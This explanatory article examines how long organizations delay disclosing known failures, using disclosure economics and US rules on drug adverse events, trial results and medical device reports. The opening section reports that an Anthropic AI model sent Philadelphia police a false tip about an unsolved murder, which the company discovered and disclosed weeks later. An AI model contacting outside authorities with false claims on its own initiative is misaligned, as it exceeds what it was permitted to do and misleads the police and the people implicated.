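# How long organizations wait to disclose known failures, and which reporting rules shorten the wait

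## What counts as delay and why organizations wait

Organizations often learn of a defect, a fraud or a data leak in their own operations well before any regulator or victim does. Governments have written mandatory reporting rules to shorten that gap for drugs, medical devices, listed companies, personal data, vehicles and now artificial intelligence. A small case from 2026 shows the stages of such a delay. On July 18, an AI model made by Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published an account on October 9.

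The first three dates come from police statements in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and the last is the publication date of Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

### Four delays

Detection delay is the time from the event to the first signal, the earliest date anyone inside the organization saw evidence of the failure. People outside the organization often don't know that date, so the date the organization says it discovered the event has to be used instead. For the Philadelphia tip, this gives a detection delay of 72 days.

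Recognition delay runs from the first signal to the date the organization accepts that it has a reportable failure. It cannot be calculated from the Philadelphia dates, which include only one internal date. Suppose an employee had seen the tip in a log on August 20 without realizing it mattered. The 72 days would then split into 33 days of detection delay and 39 of recognition delay, and the company would look rather worse, although the police would have waited just as long.

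The awareness date is the date on which a rule treats the organization as knowing of the failure. Reporting delay is the time from that date to the report to a regulator or an affected party, and publication delay is the time from that date until the public hears. If Anthropic's awareness date was September 28, its reporting delay was 9 days and its publication delay was 11 days. The two delays overlap, so adding them would count the same days twice.

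The distinction between detecting a failure and reporting it matters when choosing a remedy. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but the company took 72 days to discover the failure, and the police heard about it nine days later. A rule requiring the company to report within one day of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by eight days.

### Why the record flatters organizations

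Delay can be measured only for failures that eventually come to light. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, and found incidents dating from as early as April. Without that review, the detection delay of roughly three months would not have been known. Outsiders don't always catch what an organization misses. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own system, filed as spam, but didn't know about it until the company told them.

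Recent failures also seem to have been disclosed faster than old ones because there has been less time for long delays to appear. Among failures made public by the start of December 2026, one from January 2026 can have a delay of at most eleven months, while one from 2016 can have a delay of ten years. The slow cases from 2026 are not yet in the data, so a chart of average delay by year of event will slope downward even if organizations are not disclosing failures any sooner.

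Unreported failures do not count as late, so a rule that gets more failures reported can make delays look worse. Suppose a company has ten failures in a year, reports six of them after 20 days each, and conceals the other four. Its average delay is 20 days, and every report meets a 30-day deadline. If a better rule then leads it to report the other four after 400 days each, its average delay rises to 172 days and its on-time share falls to 60%, even though it now reports every failure. Studies of reporting delay should therefore give the number of reports alongside their timeliness and, ideally, an independent estimate of how many failures there were to report.

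The awareness date usually comes from the organization itself. The police got the September 28 date, for instance, from Anthropic. That date may well be right, but an organization that supplies its own starting point can choose a late one. An engineer might see evidence of a defect on day 0, a committee might agree on day 200 that it is a defect, and the company might report it on day 204. Under a five-day deadline that runs from the committee's decision, that report is on time.

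The most reliable dates tend to come from litigation and government investigations, where someone with the power to demand internal documents has found the first sign of the failure. These cases are not typical, because investigators pursue scandals. The evidence on delay therefore consists of large sets of official reports, with dates that make delays look shorter than they were, and a small number of well-documented disasters.

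### Why silence should not work

A well-known argument in economics holds that much of this disclosure should happen without a law requiring it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked what a law that forces sellers to disclose would add to one that only forbids them to lie. His example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague like "at least six", but may not say anything false.

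When a seller says a box holds "at least six" items, the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer takes silence to mean that the box is empty. The seller expects these conclusions and therefore states the true number.

The general version ranks the possible qualities by what a fully informed buyer would pay for each, so that p₁ < p₂ < p₃ < …. A seller of quality i can always reveal it and receive pᵢ, so the seller will never settle for a statement that brings in less. Suppose sellers of qualities 3, 6 and 7 all made the same vague statement. Buyers would offer a price between p₃ and p₇, so the seller of quality 7 would do better by revealing its quality. The price would then drop, giving the seller of quality 6 the same reason to reveal. Only quality 3 would remain, and buyers would know it. Economists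 call this process unraveling. Hiding fails even though Grossman made the case for it as strong as he could, by giving the seller no repeat customers and no reputation to protect.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, has several pieces of data and chooses which to show a buyer or regulator. It can conceal data but not falsify them. If showing the data costs nothing and the other side can detect any withholding, the other side assumes that whatever is missing is very bad, so the interested party does best by showing everything.

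These models don't describe real companies. If they did, a ban on lying would achieve most of what a reporting rule does. The problem is their assumptions about what outsiders know. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and in Milgrom's, the regulator can tell when something is missing. But the public usually can't tell whether a quiet company is hiding a failure, has never noticed one or has none.

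### Why it does work

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models a manager who may or may not have received private information. In the model, managers release good news and withhold bad news, because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to disclose.

Grossman's apples are enough to see how far this goes (the numbers that follow are an illustration and not Dye's own). Let every number of apples from 0 to 100 be equally likely, let buyers pay a dollar per expected apple, and let the seller have counted only a fraction k of the boxes. An unlabelled box is then either one that nobody has counted, worth $50 on average, or one that the seller has counted and would rather not discuss. Its price x has to equal the average value of that mixture:

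x = [(1 − k) × 50 + k × (x/100) × (x/2)] ÷ [(1 − k) + k × (x/100)]

The solution is x = 100 × √(1 − k) ÷ (1 + √(1 − k)). If the seller has counted half the boxes, an unlabelled one sells for about $41, and every seller who has counted fewer than 41 apples keeps quiet. The threshold falls to 24 when 90% of the boxes are counted, and to 9 at 99%. It reaches zero only when buyers are certain that the seller has counted, which is Grossman's case. A little doubt allows a surprising amount of concealment, since sellers still leave the worst quarter of the counted boxes unlabelled when buyers are 90% sure that the seller has counted.

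The reasoning about apples also applies to the safety of a braking system or the behavior of software. Outsiders' uncertainty about whether an organization has checked protects it when it stays silent. A duty to monitor, test or keep logs can therefore make silence more suspicious even before any duty to report applies.

Dye's model probably understates how reluctant companies are to admit defects. He confined it to information that moves a company's share price without changing its future earnings, such as an internal earnings forecast. Admitting a defect does change future earnings, through recalls, lawsuits and lost customers, and Dye himself thought it was obvious why companies rarely make such costly disclosures.

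People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers did not treat silence as a bad enough sign, at least without repeated feedback on how they had done, and senders on average predicted this accurately. A laboratory game is very different from a corporate decision, but most people who buy a car or take a drug also get very little repeated feedback about what its maker has withheld.

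### Why bad news arrives in clusters

A seller who profits from withholding information may start disclosing it when bad news arrives from elsewhere. In the earlier example, the seller has counted half the boxes and has one with 30 apples in it. Unlabelled boxes sell for $41, so the seller says nothing. When word of a poor harvest lowers that price to $25, it becomes worthwhile to label the box "30", and the seller does. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that when a manager responds to outside bad news by revealing that things are less bad than feared, the disclosure can show that the manager had been withholding information all along.

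*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models when firms choose to disclose. Investors in the model do not know whether or when a firm has learned something, and public news about the wider market is due. A firm cannot take back a disclosure, so if it discloses now, it gives up the chance that good market news will raise its price more than its own announcement would have. Even a firm with decent news may therefore wait, and Acharya, in a summary of the paper, describes a possible "information blackout" just before the public news is due. Firms stay quiet for longer if the market news is good, but many disclose at once if it is bad enough. The result depends on firms having been free to disclose before the public news came out.

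Acharya reports that earnings warnings cluster within industries while good news does not. Shared customers and suppliers would cause some bad news to cluster, but they would make good news cluster too. A wave of admissions after a scandal may therefore consist partly of old failures that firms no longer benefit from hiding, so the announcement dates are weak evidence of when the failures happened or when anyone first knew about them.

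### When one more week pays

The models above deal in share prices. An organization with a known failure also faces fines, damages and perhaps prosecution, and its choice each week comes down to a short comparison. Waiting one more week pays when

gain from that week > chance of outside exposure during it × extra penalty for having waited

The extra penalty is how much more the organization suffers if someone else exposes the failure than if it comes forward itself. It excludes costs the organization will bear either way, such as repairing the product. Suppose each week of silence is worth $200,000 in continued sales, there is a 2% chance each week that a journalist, victim or employee exposes the failure, and exposure would cost $5 million more than a voluntary report.

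| Case | Weekly gain | Chance of exposure | Extra penalty | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | Wait |
| Penalty up by half | $200,000 | 2% | $7.5 million | $150,000 | Wait |
| Exposure up by half | $200,000 | 3% | $5 million | $150,000 | Wait |
| Penalty tripled | $200,000 | 2% | $15 million | $300,000 | Report |
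| Exposure tripled | $200,000 | 6% | $5 million | $300,000 | Report |

If the numbers behind the decision stay the same from week to week, an organization that finds it worthwhile to wait one week will find it worthwhile to wait the next. A cover-up can therefore last two years without anyone there deciding that it should.

Raising the penalty by half and raising the chance of exposure by half have the same effect on the expected penalty, which is the product of the two. But if an organization still prefers to wait, only the higher chance of exposure brings the failure out sooner. It comes out after 33 weeks on average instead of 50, and the chance that it stays secret for a full year falls from 35% to 21%. A large penalty also deters less when the company could not pay it, or when the manager who decides to wait expects to have left by the time it falls due. If investigators can prove only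 half the time that the organization knew, the $5 million in the table is effectively $2.5 million.

The law needs to penalize an organization less for disclosing late than for getting caught. If an organization has already missed its deadline and the fine is the same either way, the extra penalty for getting caught is zero. The right-hand side of the comparison is then also zero, so the organization gains from every further week of silence.

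### Delay without a motive

Much delay comes from checking early evidence, which is often wrong, rather than from calculated self-interest. If one internal alarm in twenty is real, an organization that forwards every alarm immediately sends its regulator nineteen false reports for each true one, and may scare patients away from a safe drug.

Information about a failure is also scattered across the organization. The complaints desk has a letter from a customer, an engineer has an odd test result, the legal department has settled a claim, and none of them has seen what the others have. Whether the organization "knows" about the failure at that point depends on how each reporting rule defines the awareness date. Lawyers must then decide whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable event and what the company can safely put in writing.

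An organization can have separate reasons to delay publication or to publish few details. Anthropic's October report left out the names of the organizations its models had affected, partly because those organizations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Dates alone rarely separate these causes from strategic waiting. The nine days between September 28 and October 7 could have been spent checking facts, finding the right person to notify or drafting. The causes can also overlap. A company that profits from delay has little reason to hire a second safety reviewer or connect its complaints database to its engineering records, so the delay can grow without anyone concealing anything. Legal review is the hardest to classify because a lawyer working out whether a rule applies will take about as long as one looking for a reading under which it doesn't. The difference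 matters for policy because heavier fines can change a decision to wait but don't help an organization interpret a confusing test result.

### The parts of a reporting rule

Legislators have eight things to settle when they write a reporting rule, and each of them can lengthen or shorten one of the delays:

- The trigger is the event or finding that the organization must report. "Any death" leaves little to argue about. "A defect that creates an unreasonable risk" invites months of argument, all of it recognition delay.
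- The clock is the deadline together with the moment from which it runs. Five days from the first signal and five days from a committee's decision are very different rules.
- The reporter is whoever has the duty. Some rules rely on the responsible organization alone. Others add a parallel reporter, someone else who can or must report the same failure, such as a hospital, a victim or an employee, and this raises the chance of exposure.
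- The recipient may be a regulator, the people affected, investors or some combination of them. A prompt report to a regulator can still leave victims in the dark.
- The content is what the report must include. Demanding a full explanation at the outset gives the organization a reason to wait until it has one. A staged report avoids this, with a short early notice followed by a fuller account when the facts are known.
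- Publication covers whether the public sees the report, how soon and with what removed.
- The penalty is what a late or missing report costs, and whether a late report costs less than being found out.
- Protection covers the people and organizations that come forward: employees against dismissal, and sometimes the reporting company against having its own report used as an admission of fault.

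## Drugs: the 15-day rule and the Avandia record

Drug companies in the United States have 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they hear of certain kinds of harm to a patient taking one of their products. FDA keeps the dated reports in a public database, so researchers have measured lateness across more than a million cases. The rule's starting point is unusually strict because the 15 days run from the day the company hears of the harm, regardless of how the company interprets it.

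### From the patient to FDA

A patient or a doctor usually starts a report and can send it to the manufacturer or directly to FDA. Nearly all reports go to the manufacturer. In 2013, about 30,000 of 640,000 went directly to FDA, according to figures quoted in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015).

The manufacturer must then decide whether the event is both serious and unexpected. Under eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the online text of the federal regulation, serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. They also include other medical events if the patient needed treatment to avoid one of those outcomes. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it or lists only a less severe or less specific version. For example, a case of liver tissue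 dying is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis and raised liver enzymes.

If an adverse event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of "initial receipt of the information". This applies even if the company doubts that the drug was responsible, because the regulation covers any event associated with the drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". The rule leaves little room for recognition delay, since the awareness date is the day the call or letter arrives and the company doesn't need a committee's agreement before that date counts.

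The company must also investigate and send follow-up reports within 15 days of receiving new information. Events that are expected or not serious go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. A distributor or packer named on the label can send its cases to the manufacturer instead of FDA, but must do so within five days. A company that submits a report isn't admitting that the drug caused the harm.

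The company's own judgment still decides some cases. When an event comes from a study of a drug already on sale, the company owes a 15-day report only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. For drugs still in trials, a separate regulation in the eCFR starts the 15 days when the sponsor "determines that the information qualifies for reporting". That is the committee's clock from the earlier example of the engineer and the defect. (Makers of medical devices generally get 30 days.)

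The drug regulation's penalty for a late report is withdrawal of the drug's approval. That is very severe for the offense, and much of the harm would fall on patients who depend on the drug, so a company has good reason to doubt that FDA would ever use it.

### How often companies miss the deadline

The standard measurement comes from a 2015 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic. They examined 1,613,079 reports that manufacturers had sent under the 15-day rule between January 2004 and June 2014, and found that 9.94% were late. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015), 5.2% of all reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.2% took 91 to 180 days and 2.5% took more than 180 days.

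Manufacturers were late more often when reporting deaths. They sent about 88% of death reports on time, compared with 90% of reports of other events, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* (2015). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the patient's age, sex and weight, the number of drugs taken, who had told the manufacturer, and whether the report was on paper. Almost 6% of death reports took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of the rest.

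The researchers suggested that manufacturers may spend longer verifying a death, or may selectively delay the reports that would hurt them most. Marinovic and his colleagues saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months, since FDA asks companies to forward what they have received without judging its accuracy. Susan Alpert, a consultant who had worked at FDA and in industry, disagreed in a commentary in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Deadly Delays* (2016). She thought very few companies delayed on purpose, and that most reports were late because it was difficult to get autopsy notes and hospital records while respecting patients' privacy.

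Alpert's account of what staff were doing is believable, but it doesn't excuse the delay, because the rule lets a company send the autopsy notes later. The figures don't establish motive, but they limit how much of the lateness the slower reporting of deaths can explain. More than 40,000 of the roughly 160,000 late reports concerned a death. If companies had reported deaths as punctually as everything else, only about 7,000 of those late reports would have been on time, an estimate based on rounded percentages. Most of the lateness had some cause that also applied to other events, which could be anything from poor staffing to a general reluctance to send bad news.

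The true rate of late reporting was probably higher, because the manufacturer supplies the date it received the information. FDA has sent companies letters complaining that they altered these dates or downgraded events to less than "serious".

The count also leaves out the time before the manufacturer hears about a reaction. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of a patient's reaction to the report reaching FDA. For reactions not yet known to be linked to the drug, the median was 173 days for varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, 238 days for the diabetes drug exenatide and about 328 days for the antibiotic telithromycin. A 15-day limit on one step can have only a limited effect on waits this long. After FDA issued advisories about the reactions, the medians fell to 57, 87 and 16 days. Doctors and patients may well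 report faster once they know what to look for, but the medians may also have fallen because reactions that began after an advisory had less time to be reported very late.

### Sending reports straight to FDA

Ma and his colleagues proposed that doctors and patients report directly to FDA. This would remove the step where a company can delay a report, and FDA would need no new powers because anyone may already report to it. Karaca-Mandic preferred direct reporting to heavier enforcement, partly because nobody knew what the enforcement would cost.

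Requiring doctors to report side effects would be harder. Alpert asked whether the duty would fall on the doctor who prescribed the drug or the one who saw the patient afterwards, and who would gather the records. Patients who take a drug at home may not tell any doctor about a side effect.

A smaller number of direct reports from doctors and hospitals could still help if companies didn't know which cases FDA had already heard about. A manufacturer thinking of holding back a report of a death would then have to consider that the doctor or hospital might have reported it.

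China has instead shortened the deadline for the first notice. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, companies there must notify the regulator within 24 hours of any death that a marketed drug may have caused, then send a complete report within 15 days. This staged reporting lets a company verify a death after notifying the regulator.

### Cases that never reach the database

More recent evidence comes from inspections of individual companies. In March 2026, after an inspection in January and February 2025, FDA sent a warning letter to the US arm of Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy. The letter, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), describes several ways serious cases went missing.

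One consumer had a stroke while taking liraglutide, another of the company's drugs, and told the company that the drug wasn't to blame. Staff rejected the case under a written company procedure that let them reject such cases. Foreign regulators allowed this, but the US rule doesn't. In another case, staff rejected a report of a man's death as lacking a patient identifier, but FDA's inspectors found the identifier in the company's own documents. A third consumer reported suicidal thoughts on December 9, 2024. The case went into a queue for medical review a week later and stayed there until the inspectors pointed it out. FDA received it on February 5, 2025, 58 days after the consumer's report.

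Only the last of these would look like a late report in a study such as Ma's. Without the inspection, the first two would not have appeared in the study.

The company had noticed part of the problem itself and opened an internal investigation into wrongly rejected cases in April 2024. It closed the investigation that December without confirming that staff had sent the missing reports. It later told FDA that it had submitted them by February 6, 2025, the day before the inspection ended, but FDA said it couldn't verify this. The letter contains no evidence that anyone meant to hide a case. A badly worded definition and an unattended queue were enough to delay reports, and a heavier fine for concealment might not have fixed either.

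### Faster publication, same clock

FDA used to publish new adverse event reports on drugs every three months. It switched to daily updates in August 2025, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). Under the old schedule, a report waited about six weeks on average just for the quarter to end, so the switch shortened the delay before the public could see it.

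In March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform to replace seven databases that handled about 6 million reports a year. FDA (2026) said that reports on all the products it regulates would appear there in real time by the end of May. Outside researchers can now look for clusters of harm sooner. But *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, pointed out that the launch didn't change what companies have to submit. Daily publication wouldn't have revealed the Novo Nordisk case any sooner, because the report stayed in the company's queue until day 58.

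### Avandia

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, shows how a rule about reporting single cases can miss a drug's harm. Heart attacks are common among people with diabetes even without the drug, so a regulator learns very little from a report of one more. To find out whether a drug causes more heart attacks, someone has to pool the results of many trials and compare the patients who took it with those who didn't.

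Most of the dates below come from the US Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). Committee staff spent two years on the case and reviewed more than 250,000 pages of documents. The entries for 2001–2007 and 2012 come from the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

| Date | What happened |
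|---|---|
| 1999 | John Buse, a diabetes specialist, warns at conferences and in letters to FDA that Avandia may cause cardiovascular problems. GSK complains to his superiors and threatens to sue. |
| 2001–2007 | GSK leaves data from certain studies out of its safety reports to FDA. |
| March 1–2, 2007 | At a GSK meeting, an outside adviser calls the cardiovascular effect in the company's own pooled trials "small but real". |
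| May 2, 2007 | Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, submits an independent analysis of 42 trials to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. |
| May 3, 2007 | One of the journal's confidential reviewers faxes the paper to GSK. |
| May 4, 2007 | A GSK statistician finds "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". |
| May 8, 2007 | GSK's head of research tells colleagues that FDA, Nissen and GSK have reached comparable conclusions, with increases in risk of 30% to 43%. |
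| May 21, 2007 | The journal publishes Nissen's paper, which reports a 43% higher risk of heart attack. |
| July 2, 2012 | The Justice Department announces that GSK will plead guilty to failing to report safety data. |

There were two delays at once, and the delay in informing the regulator led to the guilty plea. Between 2001 and 2007, GSK's reports to FDA lacked data from some studies of Avandia after it went on sale, including two that the company had begun because European regulators were worried about its effects on the heart. These reports were meant to show whether a drug remained safe, and the 15-day deadline for reporting individual patients' cases was no substitute for them.

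The public lacked the pooled result. FDA had done its own pooled analysis by May 8, 2007, so it knew of the possible risk by then. The finding became widely known only with Nissen's paper, 13 days after FDA had its result and 80 days after the meeting at which GSK's adviser called the effect real. Both figures are minimums, since the analyses existed before the dates on which the documents mention them. In *Baucus, Grassley Find Company Failed to Promptly Alert FDA about Drug Risks* (2010), the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee also said they had found documents suggesting that GSK failed to publish studies of serious risks on time.

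Nissen was the parallel reporter in the Avandia case. GSK offered him patient-level data only if one of its own statisticians did the analysis. He refused and used trial results he could get without the company's help.

GSK rejected the Senate staff's report, saying that the staff had picked documents selectively and ignored rigorous evidence that the drug was safe. FDA scientists estimated in July 2007 that Avandia was associated with about 83,000 excess heart attacks, and the agency heavily restricted the drug in 2010. It lifted the restrictions in 2013 after concluding that Avandia did not raise the risk of heart attacks. The 83,000 figure is therefore a poor measure of any harm from the delay. But the duty to report can't depend on whether a drug proves safe, because regulators need the data to determine that.

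Most of the $3 billion that GSK paid in 2012 concerned drugs other than Avandia and other conduct, such as illegal marketing, though people often quote the full sum as the penalty for hiding Avandia's risks. The criminal fine for the unreported Avandia data was $242.6 million, and GSK paid a further $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misled doctors about the drug's safety. Avandia's worldwide sales in 2006 were nearly $3.4 billion, so the criminal fine equaled about 26 days of that year's sales, and it came at least five years after the omissions. A fine that small and that late would have done little to deter a company from delaying a report by another week.

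Avandia's history resembles that of other drugs that turned out to have serious problems. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* reviewed cases identified between 1997 and 2019 and concluded that, for ten of 15 drugs and one device, FDA had overlooked the danger, the manufacturer had hidden it, or both. The longest gap it describes involved gadodiamide, a dye used in medical scans. Lawyers discovered in 2010 that the manufacturer had a 1993 report showing fibrosis, a kind of scarring, throughout the bodies of treated mice. Because the researchers chose drugs with very serious reactions, ten out of 15 is not a rate for drugs in general.

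### The duty to post trial results

Outsiders can do what Nissen did only if they can see trial results. US law requires sponsors of many trials, both companies and universities, to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of completion. The law exempts the earliest small trials in people.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. In April 2026, FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results posted (FDA, 2026). FDA gave no time period for that figure, as the law firm King & Spalding (2026) noted, so it may not be comparable with the 36% missing in the earlier study. An independent tracker puts the missing share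 at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency.

FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for one trial, or $3.65 million a year, but it has never done so. The agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list showed eight formal notices of noncompliance by July 2026, the oldest from April 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex.

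The fines also start too late. FDA first sends a preliminary letter, then a formal notice, and the daily fine can begin only if the sponsor still hasn't complied 30 days after the notice. A sponsor can therefore miss the deadline, wait to see whether a notice comes, and then post the results without paying anything. FDA sent eight notices in a little over five years, while some 3,000 trials had missing results, so the chance of a notice was about one in 2,000 per trial per year.

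TranspariMED attributes FDA's restraint to a badly written law, under which officials have to search the files of each trial to establish whether the reporting duty applies. On March 30, 2026, the agency tried an easier approach and sent automated reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expected hundreds of missing results to follow, because similar reminders had worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted FDA to "just drop the hammer" and impose fines.

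They may both be right, since sponsors stay silent for different reasons. A university researcher with a failed trial has little to hide and little to gain from writing it up, so a reminder may be enough. A company whose share price depends on the result has a motive to stay silent that a reminder doesn't remove. Some evidence suggests that even a credible threat would considerably improve compliance. When FDA had issued only five formal notices, the campaign group UAEM found that the notices had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply.

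Reports of drug reactions are on time more often than trial results, at 90%, although enforcement of both deadlines was weak. Rita Redberg, the editor of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, wrote in 2015 that FDA had taken no disciplinary action over late reaction reports. The two rates don't show that an unenforced deadline works better for drug reactions, because they have different denominators. Ma and his colleagues could count only the reports that companies eventually sent. Sponsors have to register a trial before anyone knows how it will turn out, so the registry also shows which results are missing. If FDA had a similar list of every serious reaction that companies had heard about, the list would include the cases that Novo Nordisk rejected, and the 90% would be lower.

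## Medical devices: late reports, hidden reports and late recalls

FDA also requires makers of medical devices, from dental implants to ventilators, to report deaths and injuries involving their products. They have 30 calendar days, compared with 15 for drug companies. Device makers must also report some faults that haven't hurt anyone yet. The 30 days start as soon as any employee learns of the problem.

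### One employee is enough

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives the basic duty as it stood in June 2026. A manufacturer must report when it receives information "from any source" that reasonably suggests one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. An infusion pump that stops in a storeroom with no patient attached can therefore be reportable.

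The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) treats a manufacturer as aware of an event once any employee has information that reasonably suggests the event is reportable. The company's 30 days to report can therefore start when a repair technician has that information, even if the technician tells no one. In the earlier example, the company reported a defect 204 days after an engineer first saw evidence of it. If that evidence met the test, the report was 174 days late under the device rule.

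Under this definition, a company also can't use the excuse that one department didn't know what another had seen. In *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), FDA advises companies to ask all employees to forward complaints promptly to the unit that evaluates them.

A manufacturer has five working days to report an event that calls for action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". But those five days start only when a supervisor of regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or someone whose job involves collecting and reporting adverse events, realizes that action is necessary. A technician who notices a dangerous pattern therefore triggers only the less urgent 30-day deadline.

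Under the regulation, managers can become aware of such a risk from a trend analysis, so they can't insist on waiting for one decisive case. They still have to conclude that the risk is unreasonable and requires action, which leaves plenty of room for recognition delay. FDA can remove the need for that judgment by asking in writing for five-day reports on a particular kind of event. The clock then starts when any employee learns of such an event, but FDA can make the request only if it has already heard about the problem.

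A device maker can also decide that an event isn't reportable if it has information that would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device wasn't responsible. Drug companies can't use this exception for the reports they receive from patients and doctors. A device maker that uses it must keep the information behind the decision, and FDA inspectors may read and copy that information.

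A manufacturer must report by the deadline even if it doesn't have all the required facts. It must send what it has, explain what is missing and how it tried to find out, and send a supplement if it learns more. As with drugs, a report isn't an admission that the product caused the harm.

### What hospitals have to report

Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices, have a separate duty to report within 10 working days. A hospital must report a death to both FDA and the manufacturer, but a serious injury only to the manufacturer, unless it doesn't know who that is.

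If a hospital takes all 10 working days, or about two weeks, to report a patient's death, FDA learns of it on day 14. If the manufacturer also first learns of the death that day, it has until day 44 to send its own report, and it knows that FDA has already heard. If the patient instead survives with a permanent injury, the hospital usually reports only to the manufacturer, which has a reason to delay, and FDA may hear nothing until the manufacturer reports on day 44.

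Hospitals send FDA an annual report by January 1, listing each reportable event and the device's manufacturer. FDA could compare these lists with manufacturers' reports to look for injuries the manufacturers left out, but for an injury in January, that comparison would come almost a year later. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that didn't hurt anyone.

FDA depends heavily on manufacturers for adverse event reports. They send more than 95% of the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

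### 4.4 million reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined manufacturers' first reports to MAUDE from September 2019 to December 2022. It compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date FDA received the report. The counts below come from BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. The last column leaves out reports without a usable date.

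| Time from notification to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share of all reports | Share of dated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% | 84.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% | – |
| Total | 4,432,548 | 100% | 100% |

About 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, were definitely late. Two-thirds of those took more than 180 days, so most late reports missed the deadline by months. Only 2.5% of drug reports took more than 180 days.

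Manufacturers were late with 7.4% of death reports, 12.8% of injury reports and 14.0% of malfunction reports. The pattern for drugs was the opposite, with death reports the slowest. The device figures don't support the idea that companies hold back the worst news longest, but the categories are unreliable. According to MedTech Dive's account of the study, manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the 7.4% excludes those deaths.

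Reports on riskier devices were also more likely to be late. Among dated reports, 22.4% of those on class III devices (the highest risk) were late, compared with 6.9% of those on class I devices (the lowest). The regulation gives manufacturers the same 30 days to report for all three classes. More complicated devices may take longer to investigate, but the rule lets manufacturers report before they finish investigating.

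The study probably missed some late reports on urgent hazards. MAUDE doesn't show which reports were due within five working days, so the researchers judged every report against the 30-day limit. A report of an urgent hazard that took 25 days would therefore have counted as on time.

### What the missing dates do

BMJ Group announced that more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but that figure combines 600,497 late reports with 685,094 that had no usable date. The paper described these reports more cautiously, as "not demonstrably" on time, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025).

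The true share of late reports lies between 13.5%, if every undated report was on time, and 29.0%, if every one was late. If undated reports were late as often as dated ones, the share would be 16.0%, but there isn't much reason to assume that they were. A company has more reason to leave the date blank on a two-year-old report than on a two-day-old one. But some of the dates were invalid because they implied that FDA had received the report before the manufacturer knew of the event, and those look more like clerical errors than attempts to hide anything.

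Manufacturers also supplied the dates that are present, and Everhart and his colleagues acknowledged that some may be wrong. Even the lower limit of 13.5% depends on companies having dated their reports honestly.

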